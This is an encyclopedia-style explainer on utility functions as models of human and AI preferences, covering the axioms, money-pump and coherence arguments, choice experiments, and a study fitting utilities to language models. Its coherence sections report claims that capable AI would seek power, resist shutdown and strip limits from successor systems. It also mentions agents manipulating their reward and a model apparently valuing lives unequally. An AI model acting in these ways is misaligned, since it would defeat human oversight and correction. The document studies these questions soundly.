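# Utility functions and their alternatives as models of human and AI preferences

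## What a utility function is and what it assumes

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, so that an agent can rank uncertain options by the expected value of that number and pick the highest. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and AI researchers use them to set goals for machines and predict their behavior. The modern theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book gave conditions on an agent's preferences under which such a function exists. Critics doubt that people meet those conditions, that trained AI systems meet them, or that anyone should want an AI system to meet them. People who argue about utility functions often conflate these separate doubts.

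### From preferences to numbers

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything relevant to the agent's preferences. The theory starts with a preference relation, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, meaning that A and B have exactly equal value to it.

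Economists and philosophers often disagree about what it means to rank one option above another. Many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters when someone has to take one of two options. On the first view, she must prefer one or be indifferent, because she will take one of them. On the second, she may choose without having formed any view about which is better.

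A ranking determines only the order of the numbers assigned to outcomes. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and his fellow "ordinalists" argued that choices reveal only an order. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Such numbers are not enough for decisions under risk. If one coin flip is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second flip now looks better.

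The way out, which Frank Ramsey found in 1926 and von Neumann found again later, was to ask people about gambles. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* offers a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

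EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Suppose an agent's utilities for $100, $200 and $300 are 0, 0.7 and 1. A lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200 has expected utility 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44, so the agent would prefer a certain $200, which has utility 0.7. The agent would also prefer a certain $200 to an even chance of $100 or $300, which pays $200 on average but has an expected utility of only 0.5. Utility is therefore not the same as money, and the model can represent ordinary caution about money.

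The same arithmetic can be run backwards to measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, varying the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75. This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility, which she might not. She might, for instance, prefer Bangkok to every lottery between the other two cities, even though she ranks it below Cardiff, in which case the procedure cannot assign Bangkok a number.

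### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what conditions preferences must meet for the method to succeed, now usually stated as four axioms.

1. Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A diner looking at two dishes prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk.
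3. Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A person who crosses the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill accepts a minute chance of death for a small gain.
4. Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear prefers a coin flip for an apple or nothing to a coin flip for a pear or nothing.

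None of these axioms is a truth of logic. Completeness seems plausible when an agent compares two investment portfolios, but much less so in the Stanford Encyclopedia's other example, where the agent must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity rules out any outcome that is infinitely better or worse than another. Many people would say that no chance of $10 is worth any risk to their lives, although they accept a small risk of death when they cross the street. The textbook adds a further axiom, that an agent cares only about the final probabilities and not about how many draws produce them. Other presentations build this into the definition of a lottery.

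The theorem applies to an agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. Any two such functions for the same agent differ only in their zero and their unit.

In outline, the proof assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best outcome a utility of 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the worst and the best, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing an outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent doesn't change the larger lottery's rank. If our traveller faces an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, she can replace Bangkok with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. This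 gives her a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and 0.375 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers a larger chance.

The theorem shows that a utility function exists, but not that the agent calculates with it or has ever thought about it. Nor does the theorem alone show that a rational agent maximises expected utility. That conclusion also requires that rational preferences obey the axioms and that the function accurately measures how much the agent wants things. Both are disputed philosophical premises.

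Von Neumann and Morgenstern also take the probabilities as given. Their agent faces lotteries with known odds, as in a casino. A commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers this a serious problem, since agents in the world mostly have to work out the odds for themselves. Another replies that a few sources of known odds are enough to infer the probabilities an agent gives to other events. If an agent is indifferent between a 60% chance of a prize and getting the same prize if it rains, we can conclude that it gives rain a probability of 60%. The reply seems right, though it assumes that we can separate the agent's beliefs about the odds from its preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage had already addressed the main worry in 1954 with a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His theorem needs stronger axioms, including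 that the agent has preferences over some acts that nobody could perform.

### The arbitrary zero and unit

The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 0.75 and 1. The rule u′ = 4u + 1 turns these into 1, 4 and 5, which represent the same preferences, since Bangkok's utility is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant leaves every preference unchanged, including preferences between lotteries. Temperature scales work the same way. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as the other depends on the scale.

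This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it causes problems when someone wants to add two agents' utility functions. Suppose Ann has the traveller's preferences, Ben's utilities for the three cities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the two must travel together. A friend proposes that they go to the city where the sum of their utilities is highest.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
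| Ann | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Ann + Ben | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | Bangkok |
| Ann + 4 × Ben | 4 | 2.75 | 1 | Amsterdam |
| 4 × Ann + Ben | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | Cardiff |

Each row of sums uses a correct utility function for Ann and a correct one for Ben, but each gives a different city the highest total. (Shifting the zero of either scale doesn't change which city wins, because it adds the same constant to all three.) Even if we knew everything about both people's preferences, we couldn't tell which row to use. Someone has to decide how much of Ann's scale is worth one unit of Ben's, and the axioms don't settle that judgement about fairness or importance. Running both scales from 0 to 1, as in the first row of sums, is one such judgement. It treats the gap between Ann's best and worst cities as equal to the gap between Ben's, though Ann might be content anywhere and Ben might dread Cardiff.

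The two functions can also belong to a single AI system. Attainable-utility preservation is a method that penalises an action for changing how well a set of other goals could still be achieved. A designer who combines this penalty with the goal of promoting human welfare has to pick an exchange rate between them in the same way.

### Welfare, reward and scores

Several other quantities are called utility or mistaken for it. The oldest is welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense covers whatever the agent cares about, selfish or not. A father who leaves a comfortable job so that his daughter can study abroad has chosen the option with the higher utility, by his own preferences, but very possibly the one with the lower welfare for himself. Even for a perfectly selfish person, the numbers come from attitudes to gambles. Bangkok's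 score of 0.75 reflects which risks the traveller would take for Cardiff. Concluding that Bangkok would add three quarters as much to her happiness as Cardiff would requires a further argument. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls Savage's warning against confusing the new concept with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and cites Wakker's view that its use in welfare theory is open to dispute.

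Most current AI systems are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. In training, a program runs the system on many examples, scores the results and adjusts the numbers to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions or outputs based on what it observes. The training distribution is the range of situations the system learned from, and the test distribution is the range it meets in use. These differ for a cleaning robot that is trained in offices and then used in a hospital. Two utility functions could agree about everything that happened in the offices but disagree about the hospital, so good performance in training does not show which of them describes the robot, or whether either does.

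In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, reward is a number that the training program assigns at each step as the system acts. Training pushes the system's policy towards higher total reward over time. A utility function, if the trained system has one, would describe the preferences that result from training, and whether it matches the reward is an empirical question. The two can also differ in what they can express. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward which depends only on the present state cannot capture preferences about how things unfold over time. For example, someone may want an apology to come before a favour. A utility function over whole histories can represent that preference.

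A reward model's score is another kind of number. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better and fit a function, called a reward model, that gives the chosen answers higher scores. The score estimates, from a limited sample, which output those people would pick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that this method assumes from the start that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The method would produce scores even if that assumption were false.

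### Four claims about the right model

Someone who calls a utility function "the right model" may be making any of four claims. The first is that people behave approximately as though they maximised expected utility. The second is that the model describes trained AI systems, or will as they grow more capable. The third is that rationality requires agents to fit the model, so an agent whose preferences break the axioms is making a mistake. The fourth is that engineers should give AI systems a utility function to maximise. People understandably confuse these claims. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use the same theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices.

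The claim about human choice and the claim about rationality call for different evidence. Experiments with people test the first, and many people violate the independence axiom in a pair of lottery problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. This is evidence against the model as a description of human choice, but not against the claim about rationality, because people may simply be making mistakes. Defending that claim requires other arguments, such as money-pump arguments, in which an agent who breaks an axiom accepts a series of trades and ends up worse off by its own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) offers such arguments for every axiom.

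Even if such arguments succeed, they do not show that trained AI systems maximise expected utility, any more than they show that people do. That conclusion also requires some pressure towards rational preferences, whether from training, competition or the system's own reflection, and the strength of that pressure is an empirical question. For this reason, the post on utility functions separates two versions of the claim, one about the first machines with general human-level ability and one about machines far beyond that level. It tentatively suggests that the pressure grows with capability, but admits that this picture could be wrong in many ways.

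The claim about AI systems also needs some limit on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can include every detail of the system's own conduct, then a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour, even a broken thermostat's, and so predicts nothing.

The claim about design is the most separate from the others, since engineers can build systems that describe nobody and that no theory of rationality requires. Human inconsistency does not rule out designing a system with a utility function. Another commenter on the same post argues that no system could perfectly satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so a utility function may be a reasonable compromise. A proof that ideally rational agents maximise expected utility would not oblige anyone to build such an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour tool-like systems whose preferences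 are coherent within a limited task and which no single utility function represents. Choosing between such designs requires asking how each would behave in use, especially in situations its training did not cover.

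## The coherence argument for utility functions

The best-known reason for expecting capable AI systems to have utility functions is that an agent without one will sometimes throw away things it values. AI safety researchers call this the coherence argument. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), traces it to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Philosophers use money-pump arguments to show what rationality requires, and defenders of the coherence argument use them to predict how machines will behave.

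1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, then in some series of choices the agent will end up worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not accept such losses.
3. So a utility function will represent the preferences of any sufficiently capable AI system.

Defenders often add that such a system would pursue goals in the ordinary sense, gather power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down. The argument is alarming because of these added claims, which need separate support.

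### A money pump for circular preferences

The argument is most persuasive when preferences are circular. Gustafsson imagines an academic whose dean offers her three contracts, A, B, and C. The academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 for each exchange.

| Exchange | Why she accepts | Contract she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $0 |
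| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | $20 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | $40 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. The fee can be any size, as long as she likes each new contract enough to pay it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gets the same result in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with pizza toppings and a single one-cent fee, since only one exchange in the circle needs a fee.

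No utility function fits her preferences, because one would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. She can stop the losses by giving up any one of the three preferences, though the money pump doesn't determine which one.

### Planning ahead and remembering past choices

The dean's scheme relies on the academic considering one exchange at a time. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing any of them ends the negotiation. She can then reason backwards. If she ever held B, she would pay for A and finish with A and $60 less. So once she holds C, she is choosing between C for a total of $20 and A for a total of $60. She keeps C. This is an ordinary purchase, since she has paid one fee for a contract she prefers to her original one.

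A cleverer dean can turn her foresight against her. Suppose that she has no contract yet and he announces three offers:

1. She can take A now for $20, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can take B for free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can choose between A and C, both free.

At the last step she would choose C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second step she is effectively choosing between B and C, and she would take B. The opening choice is therefore between A for $20 and B for free. If she prefers A to B by enough, she pays the $20, even though she could have had A for free by waiting twice. Planning ahead leads her to pay in this scheme rather than protecting her from it.

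Remembering what she has turned down can protect her. Thornley describes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than something you have already turned down. Under this policy, the academic waits at the first step. She can't take B at the second step, because she has turned down A for $20 and prefers that to B. At the third and last step she can't take C, because she has turned down B and prefers it to C. She therefore gets A for free, although she prefers C to A. With circular preferences, then, the policy sometimes requires her to act against her preferences. Thornley intends it mainly for agents with incomplete preferences. He argues that they never have to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming.

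In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *there are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson classes the policy as a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when an agent choosing afresh would have no reason to take the next step. In his view, an option that is no longer available should not affect what an agent chooses now. Thornley replies that this objection concerns what rational agents should do. He is willing to grant that an agent has no reason to follow the policy, because he claims only that advanced AI systems might follow it. He adds that most people let the past affect their choices, and that machines could be better than people at remembering what they turned down.

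Thornley's reply seems right as a point about prediction. An engineer could build a system that checks a log of rejected options, whether or not philosophers consider it rational. But that doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a system.

### The missing theorem

Defenders of the coherence argument often say that theorems establish its first premise, the one about losses. Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them establishes it.

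| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have a utility function | They don't mention losses |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | It mentions neither losses nor preferences |
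| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats across the board maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the four axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify those two axioms, but Thornley argues that they are not theorems. They depend on assumptions about how agents choose, such as that an agent ignores what it has already turned down.

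Several replies to his post concern its title. One commenter thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a coherence theorem, and compares Thornley to someone who denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. Thornley correctly answers that the premise about losses still lacks a proof, however people use the label. The premise could still be plausible without one, and the more interesting replies try to repair it.

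One commenter offers a repair in three steps. First, an exploiter can use a money pump against an agent with circular preferences. Second, if an agent can't compare two options, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a circle. Third, with both ruled out, the complete class theorem applies. Thornley objects to the second step, arguing that an agent with a memory will refuse the swap that completes the circle. He also objects that avoiding circles is a weaker condition than transitivity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about A and C, her preferences are neither circular nor transitive.

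Another commenter tries to money-pump her anyway, by first offering her A or C. She may take C. If she is then charged a penny to move to B and another to move to A, she has paid two pennies for something she could have had for free. Thornley answers that if she knew the later offers, she would foresee this and take A at the start. If she didn't know them, the loss may be due to her ignorance rather than her preferences. An agent with a utility function can also turn down A because it expects a better offer, and then find only worse ones.

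In the same exchange, however, Thornley says he has become less convinced that we should assume advance knowledge when predicting what AI systems will do. He allows that without this assumption, there may be reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences. This concession is significant because hardly any agent outside a thought experiment knows every offer it will receive. It does not provide a similar defence of completeness, and in a later restatement Thornley frames the question as whether advanced systems will satisfy all four axioms.

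Another reply is that the dispute requires too much precision. A powerful AI system might satisfy the axioms except in one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, it would have no utility function, but that wouldn't reassure anyone worried about it. This reply works for a system with one trivial exception, but a system that couldn't compare many important options might behave very differently from a maximiser, and Thornley's argument allows for such systems too.

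### When nobody offers the trades

Even if every agent without a utility function were exploitable in principle, capable systems would still need a reason to acquire one. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion asks who would money-pump a superintelligence. In the example of the dean and the academic, the dean knows the academic's preferences, controls all the offers and has time to exploit them, but few situations are like that. Financial markets come closest, since traders look for inconsistent prices and profit from them. But a system could learn to be consistent about prices without becoming consistent about everything else.

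An agent with cyclic preferences can lose out even when no one exploits it. One commenter on Thornley's post describes an agent that would rather be near apples than bananas, bananas than carrots, and carrots than apples. In a room with all three, it may walk between them forever. An agent can also get stuck while deliberating, if it keeps replacing its best plan so far with another and never acts. Either way, it loses time or energy, and a training process that rewards finished work would tend to remove the cyclic preferences.

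This does push the agent towards consistency, but mainly in the circles it actually runs into. The agent can also prevent the loss without changing its underlying preferences. A robot circling between three charging stations could stay at the first one it reaches, and an academic who notices that she is back where she started could stop paying.

Becoming consistent also has disadvantages. To compare every pair of options, an agent has to think about pairs it may never meet. One participant in the forum discussion supposes that closing some gaps in its preferences would take an agent a hundred times as much thought, while closing them arbitrarily would make its preferences intransitive. Such an agent could use its resources better by leaving the gaps open. Consistency can also require giving up a preference. If the academic really does care about all three comparisons, dropping one means losing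 something she values to avoid a loss that may never occur. How consistent a system becomes therefore depends on which losses it meets and how much thought or value it must give up to prevent them.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2018, which applies to advanced AI systems as much as to a broken thermostat. If outcomes are whole histories, this utility function fits any system:

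u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, credits Shah with the point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Even the academic maximises a utility function, and has lost nothing she values, if she cares about whole negotiations and ranks a history in which she pays the dean $60 above all others.

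If outcomes can be whole histories, the coherence argument's conclusion is true but rules out no behaviour. It does rule out some behaviour if outcomes are something narrower, such as contracts and money, but then we need a reason to think that the system cares only about those things.

Thornley makes a similar point with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, we should expect it to stop once it notices the loss, but if it cares about sequences of swaps, we have no reason to expect any change. So we can't use the money pump to predict what the agent will do until we specify what its preferences are about.

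### Restricting what counts as an outcome

The obvious remedy is to limit how finely anyone may distinguish outcomes. Philosophers were debating such limits well before the AI discussion, because finer descriptions also rescue expected utility theory from many apparent counterexamples. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No utility function over slices alone fits these choices, because he prefers medium to small in the first case and small to medium in the second. A utility function can fit them if outcomes also include manners, for example by assigning 2 to a medium slice taken politely, 1 to a small slice taken politely, and 0 to the largest slice on the plate.

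Schwarz's *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* discusses two proposals for when such a redescription is legitimate. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Gustafsson would treat them as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Both rules seem to allow the guest's redescription, since it is reasonable to care about manners. Neither would help the academic, unless it is reasonable to care about repeating the cycle at $20 a turn, so the restricted theory again forbids some preferences.

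Schwarz rejects these limits. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x anyway and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule, her utility function has to give x and y the same number, so paying for x counts as a failure to maximise. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she is doing what she should, given what she wants, and the fault lies in what she wants. He accepts that any behaviour fits the theory, because he wants a general account of how goals, beliefs and actions are related. Economists who want to predict what consumers will buy need a more restrictive theory, and so do people who want to predict what AI systems will do.

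Rules about what it is reasonable to care about are the wrong kind of restriction for that purpose, since a trained system may care about unreasonable things. Consider a warehouse robot that carries a crate from bay A to bay C, then to bay B, then back to A, using up battery charge on each trip. Suppose we describe outcomes only by the crate's position and the remaining charge, and assume that the robot prefers more charge to less. Then no utility function fits its behaviour, because it ends with the crate where it started and less charge. Under these assumptions, the hypothesis that the robot maximises a utility function is testable, and in this case it is false.

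Suppose we add the crate's route to the description. A utility function that rewards visiting every bay then fits perfectly, and perhaps the robot's designers wanted that. To find out, we could block the path to bay C. If the robot finds another way there, the route hypothesis has correctly predicted new behavior. If it keeps driving into the barrier, a list of its habitual movements may describe it better than any goal. The restriction does restore content, as its defenders claim, but the evidence for a particular restriction has to come from watching the robot, because no theorem can supply it.

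Another way to restrict the theory is to require a simple utility function. The function that gives 1 to whatever the system does is as complicated as the system's behaviour, so it doesn't make that behaviour easier to predict. "Win the game" is a short description of what a chess program pursues, and it helps us predict a lot about the program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. Perhaps highly capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity might be part of that connection, but money-pump arguments don't establish this, because an agent can avoid every money pump while maximising an extremely complicated function.

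### From theorems to training

In the most direct answer to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues for a pressure, rather than a certainty, towards systems that consistently make certain outcomes more likely. She acknowledges that the situations in which an incoherent agent does worse may never arise. Her claim is easier to defend than the original conclusion, but the effect on a system depends on how strong this pressure is and what other pressures act on it.

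In 2025 and 2026 the debate has moved towards those other pressures, especially what developers can train and what customers want. One point in the newer debate is that coherence alone does not explain why an AI system would try to control the world outside its task, since a system can satisfy all the axioms without being dangerous in the way the coherence argument suggests. For example, a trading system might copy a ruthless profit-maximiser whenever the next trade is legal and otherwise do nothing. A utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it represents the system perfectly, yet the system will never break the law for money. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without trying to tamper with its opponent's clock.

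Whether developers will build such systems depends partly on how difficult and expensive they are to train. Results are easier to reward than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of the day, for example, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer could train one system purely for results and then train another to imitate it within limits, but this requires two training runs, and the unrestricted system might be dangerous if it were capable enough. Another training method, MONA, rewards an agent for its current step and for an overseer's approval of its action, instead of for everything that follows, so the agent has less to gain from a long scheme to manipulate its reward.

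People who still expect powerful maximisers can answer that systems focused on results will be easier to train and more competitive, and that once AI systems design their successors, they will remove limits that get in the way. These are serious reasons for concern, and they do not rely on the coherence argument. Their strength depends on how much the limits reduce performance, how well people supervise the systems, and whether a system comes to value a limit or treat it as an obstacle.

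Greater capability does not always bring greater coherence. A student who crams the definitions and theorems in a new textbook can solve problems she couldn't solve before, even though her new knowledge fits poorly with her other beliefs. A language model might likewise gain skills faster than those skills become consistent with each other. Researchers can measure how consistent a model's choices are by having it make many of them and checking whether one utility function fits them all.

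## How far human and language-model choices fit a utility function

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have fitted utility functions to some of people's choices and checked how well they predict the rest. AI researchers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots. One utility function predicts most of people's choices between gambles, but its errors are systematic. A utility function can predict a language model's choices from a fixed list very well, but a good fit to the list is a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

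### The Allais choices

Allais's two problems are easiest to follow as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In the first, a person chooses between A and B, and in the second between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

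Many people choose $1 million for certain (A) over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B), because A is sure to make them rich. They then choose a 10% chance of $5 million (D) over an 11% chance of $1 million (C). To see whether a utility function can fit both choices, let nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of x. Choosing A over B requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, which simplifies to 0.11x > 0.10. Choosing D over C requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so no value of x fits both choices.

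These choices violate the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. The two problems are identical on the remaining tickets.

Savage, who extended the theory to unknown odds, first chose A and D. After laying the problems out by ticket, he switched from D to C and concluded that he had made a mistake. Others stand by A and D. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has given up a certain million, and may feel much worse than if she had drawn it after choosing D. If so, winning nothing is a different outcome in the two problems, and a utility function can fit her choices. As with the polite guest and his cake, whether a utility function fits depends on how finely we describe outcomes.

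### Circular choices between gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people whose choices break transitivity. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded sectors of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and some people chose the one with the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and the same people chose the one with the better chance. Their choices therefore formed a cycle. Tversky had picked these participants because an earlier session suggested that they would choose this way, so his result doesn't show how common such cycles are.

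Later researchers doubted that even these people had circular preferences. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Tversky looked at which gamble each person picked more often. Suppose a woman's ranking of A, B and C changes with her mood. A third of the time it is A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She will pick A over B two times in three, and she will pick B over C and C over A just as often. Her usual choices form a circle, though she never has a circular preference. Researchers who repeated the experiment found that shifting rankings could account for most participants' choices. The evidence for stable circular preferences is therefore weaker than the evidence that people break independence, but a person with shifting rankings doesn't have one lasting utility function either.

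### Thousands of choices between gambles

Problems designed to produce violations of the theory don't show how often it fails in general. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid participants according to one of their choices. According to the notes to the public dataset, *choices13k*, each participant answered a problem five times and the researchers averaged the answers over participants, so the theories had to predict how often a group of people would choose each gamble.

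Earlier researchers usually tested a specific formula for the utility of money. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility function for money but had to use the stated probabilities. In prospect theory, which Tversky developed with Daniel Kahneman, people can also weight the probabilities, for example by treating a 5% chance as if it were 8%. The least restricted network received both gambles and could combine the numbers in any way. The researchers then measured how often each model picked the same gamble as the majority on problems they had not used for fitting.

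| Model | What it allows | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Weighted probabilities as well | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weightings, combined according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any use of the numbers in both gambles | 84.81% |

Expected utility does well here, achieving about 90% of the unrestricted network's improvement over a coin toss, which would agree with the majority half the time. None of the 21 other well-known theories tested beat prospect theory. The network's remaining advantage is more than noise, because it was measured on problems the network had never seen. The largest gain came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative, which expected utility does not allow.

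The average choices of a crowd of perfect expected-utility maximisers might not fit any single utility function if the people differ in their caution, so 81% could understate how well the theory describes each person. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their models to individuals, the mixture still beat the best standard formula for prospect theory, but only slightly (an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063). Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find it surprising that some models explain over 90% of the variation in risky choices, given how random such choices are. A difference of a point or two in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how people decide.

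### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known study of language models covers far more than money. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, using both orders. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about next, concentrating on those the model seemed to value about equally.

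The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as though the language model drew a slightly different utility for the outcome each time it chose. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If the averages are equal, it gives 50%.

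Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of more capable models better. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. As scores rose, the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

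A consistent ranking does not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements, because their utilities must also predict choices between lotteries. Thurstonian utilities are based on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so they may not predict those choices. The researchers tested this by adding lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to the outcomes being ranked. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes, and the gap was smaller in more capable models. This is better evidence for the utility model than the absence of circular preferences, since a system could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still fail this test.

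They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models had developed coherent value systems, including some alarming values. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

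### What a good fit shows

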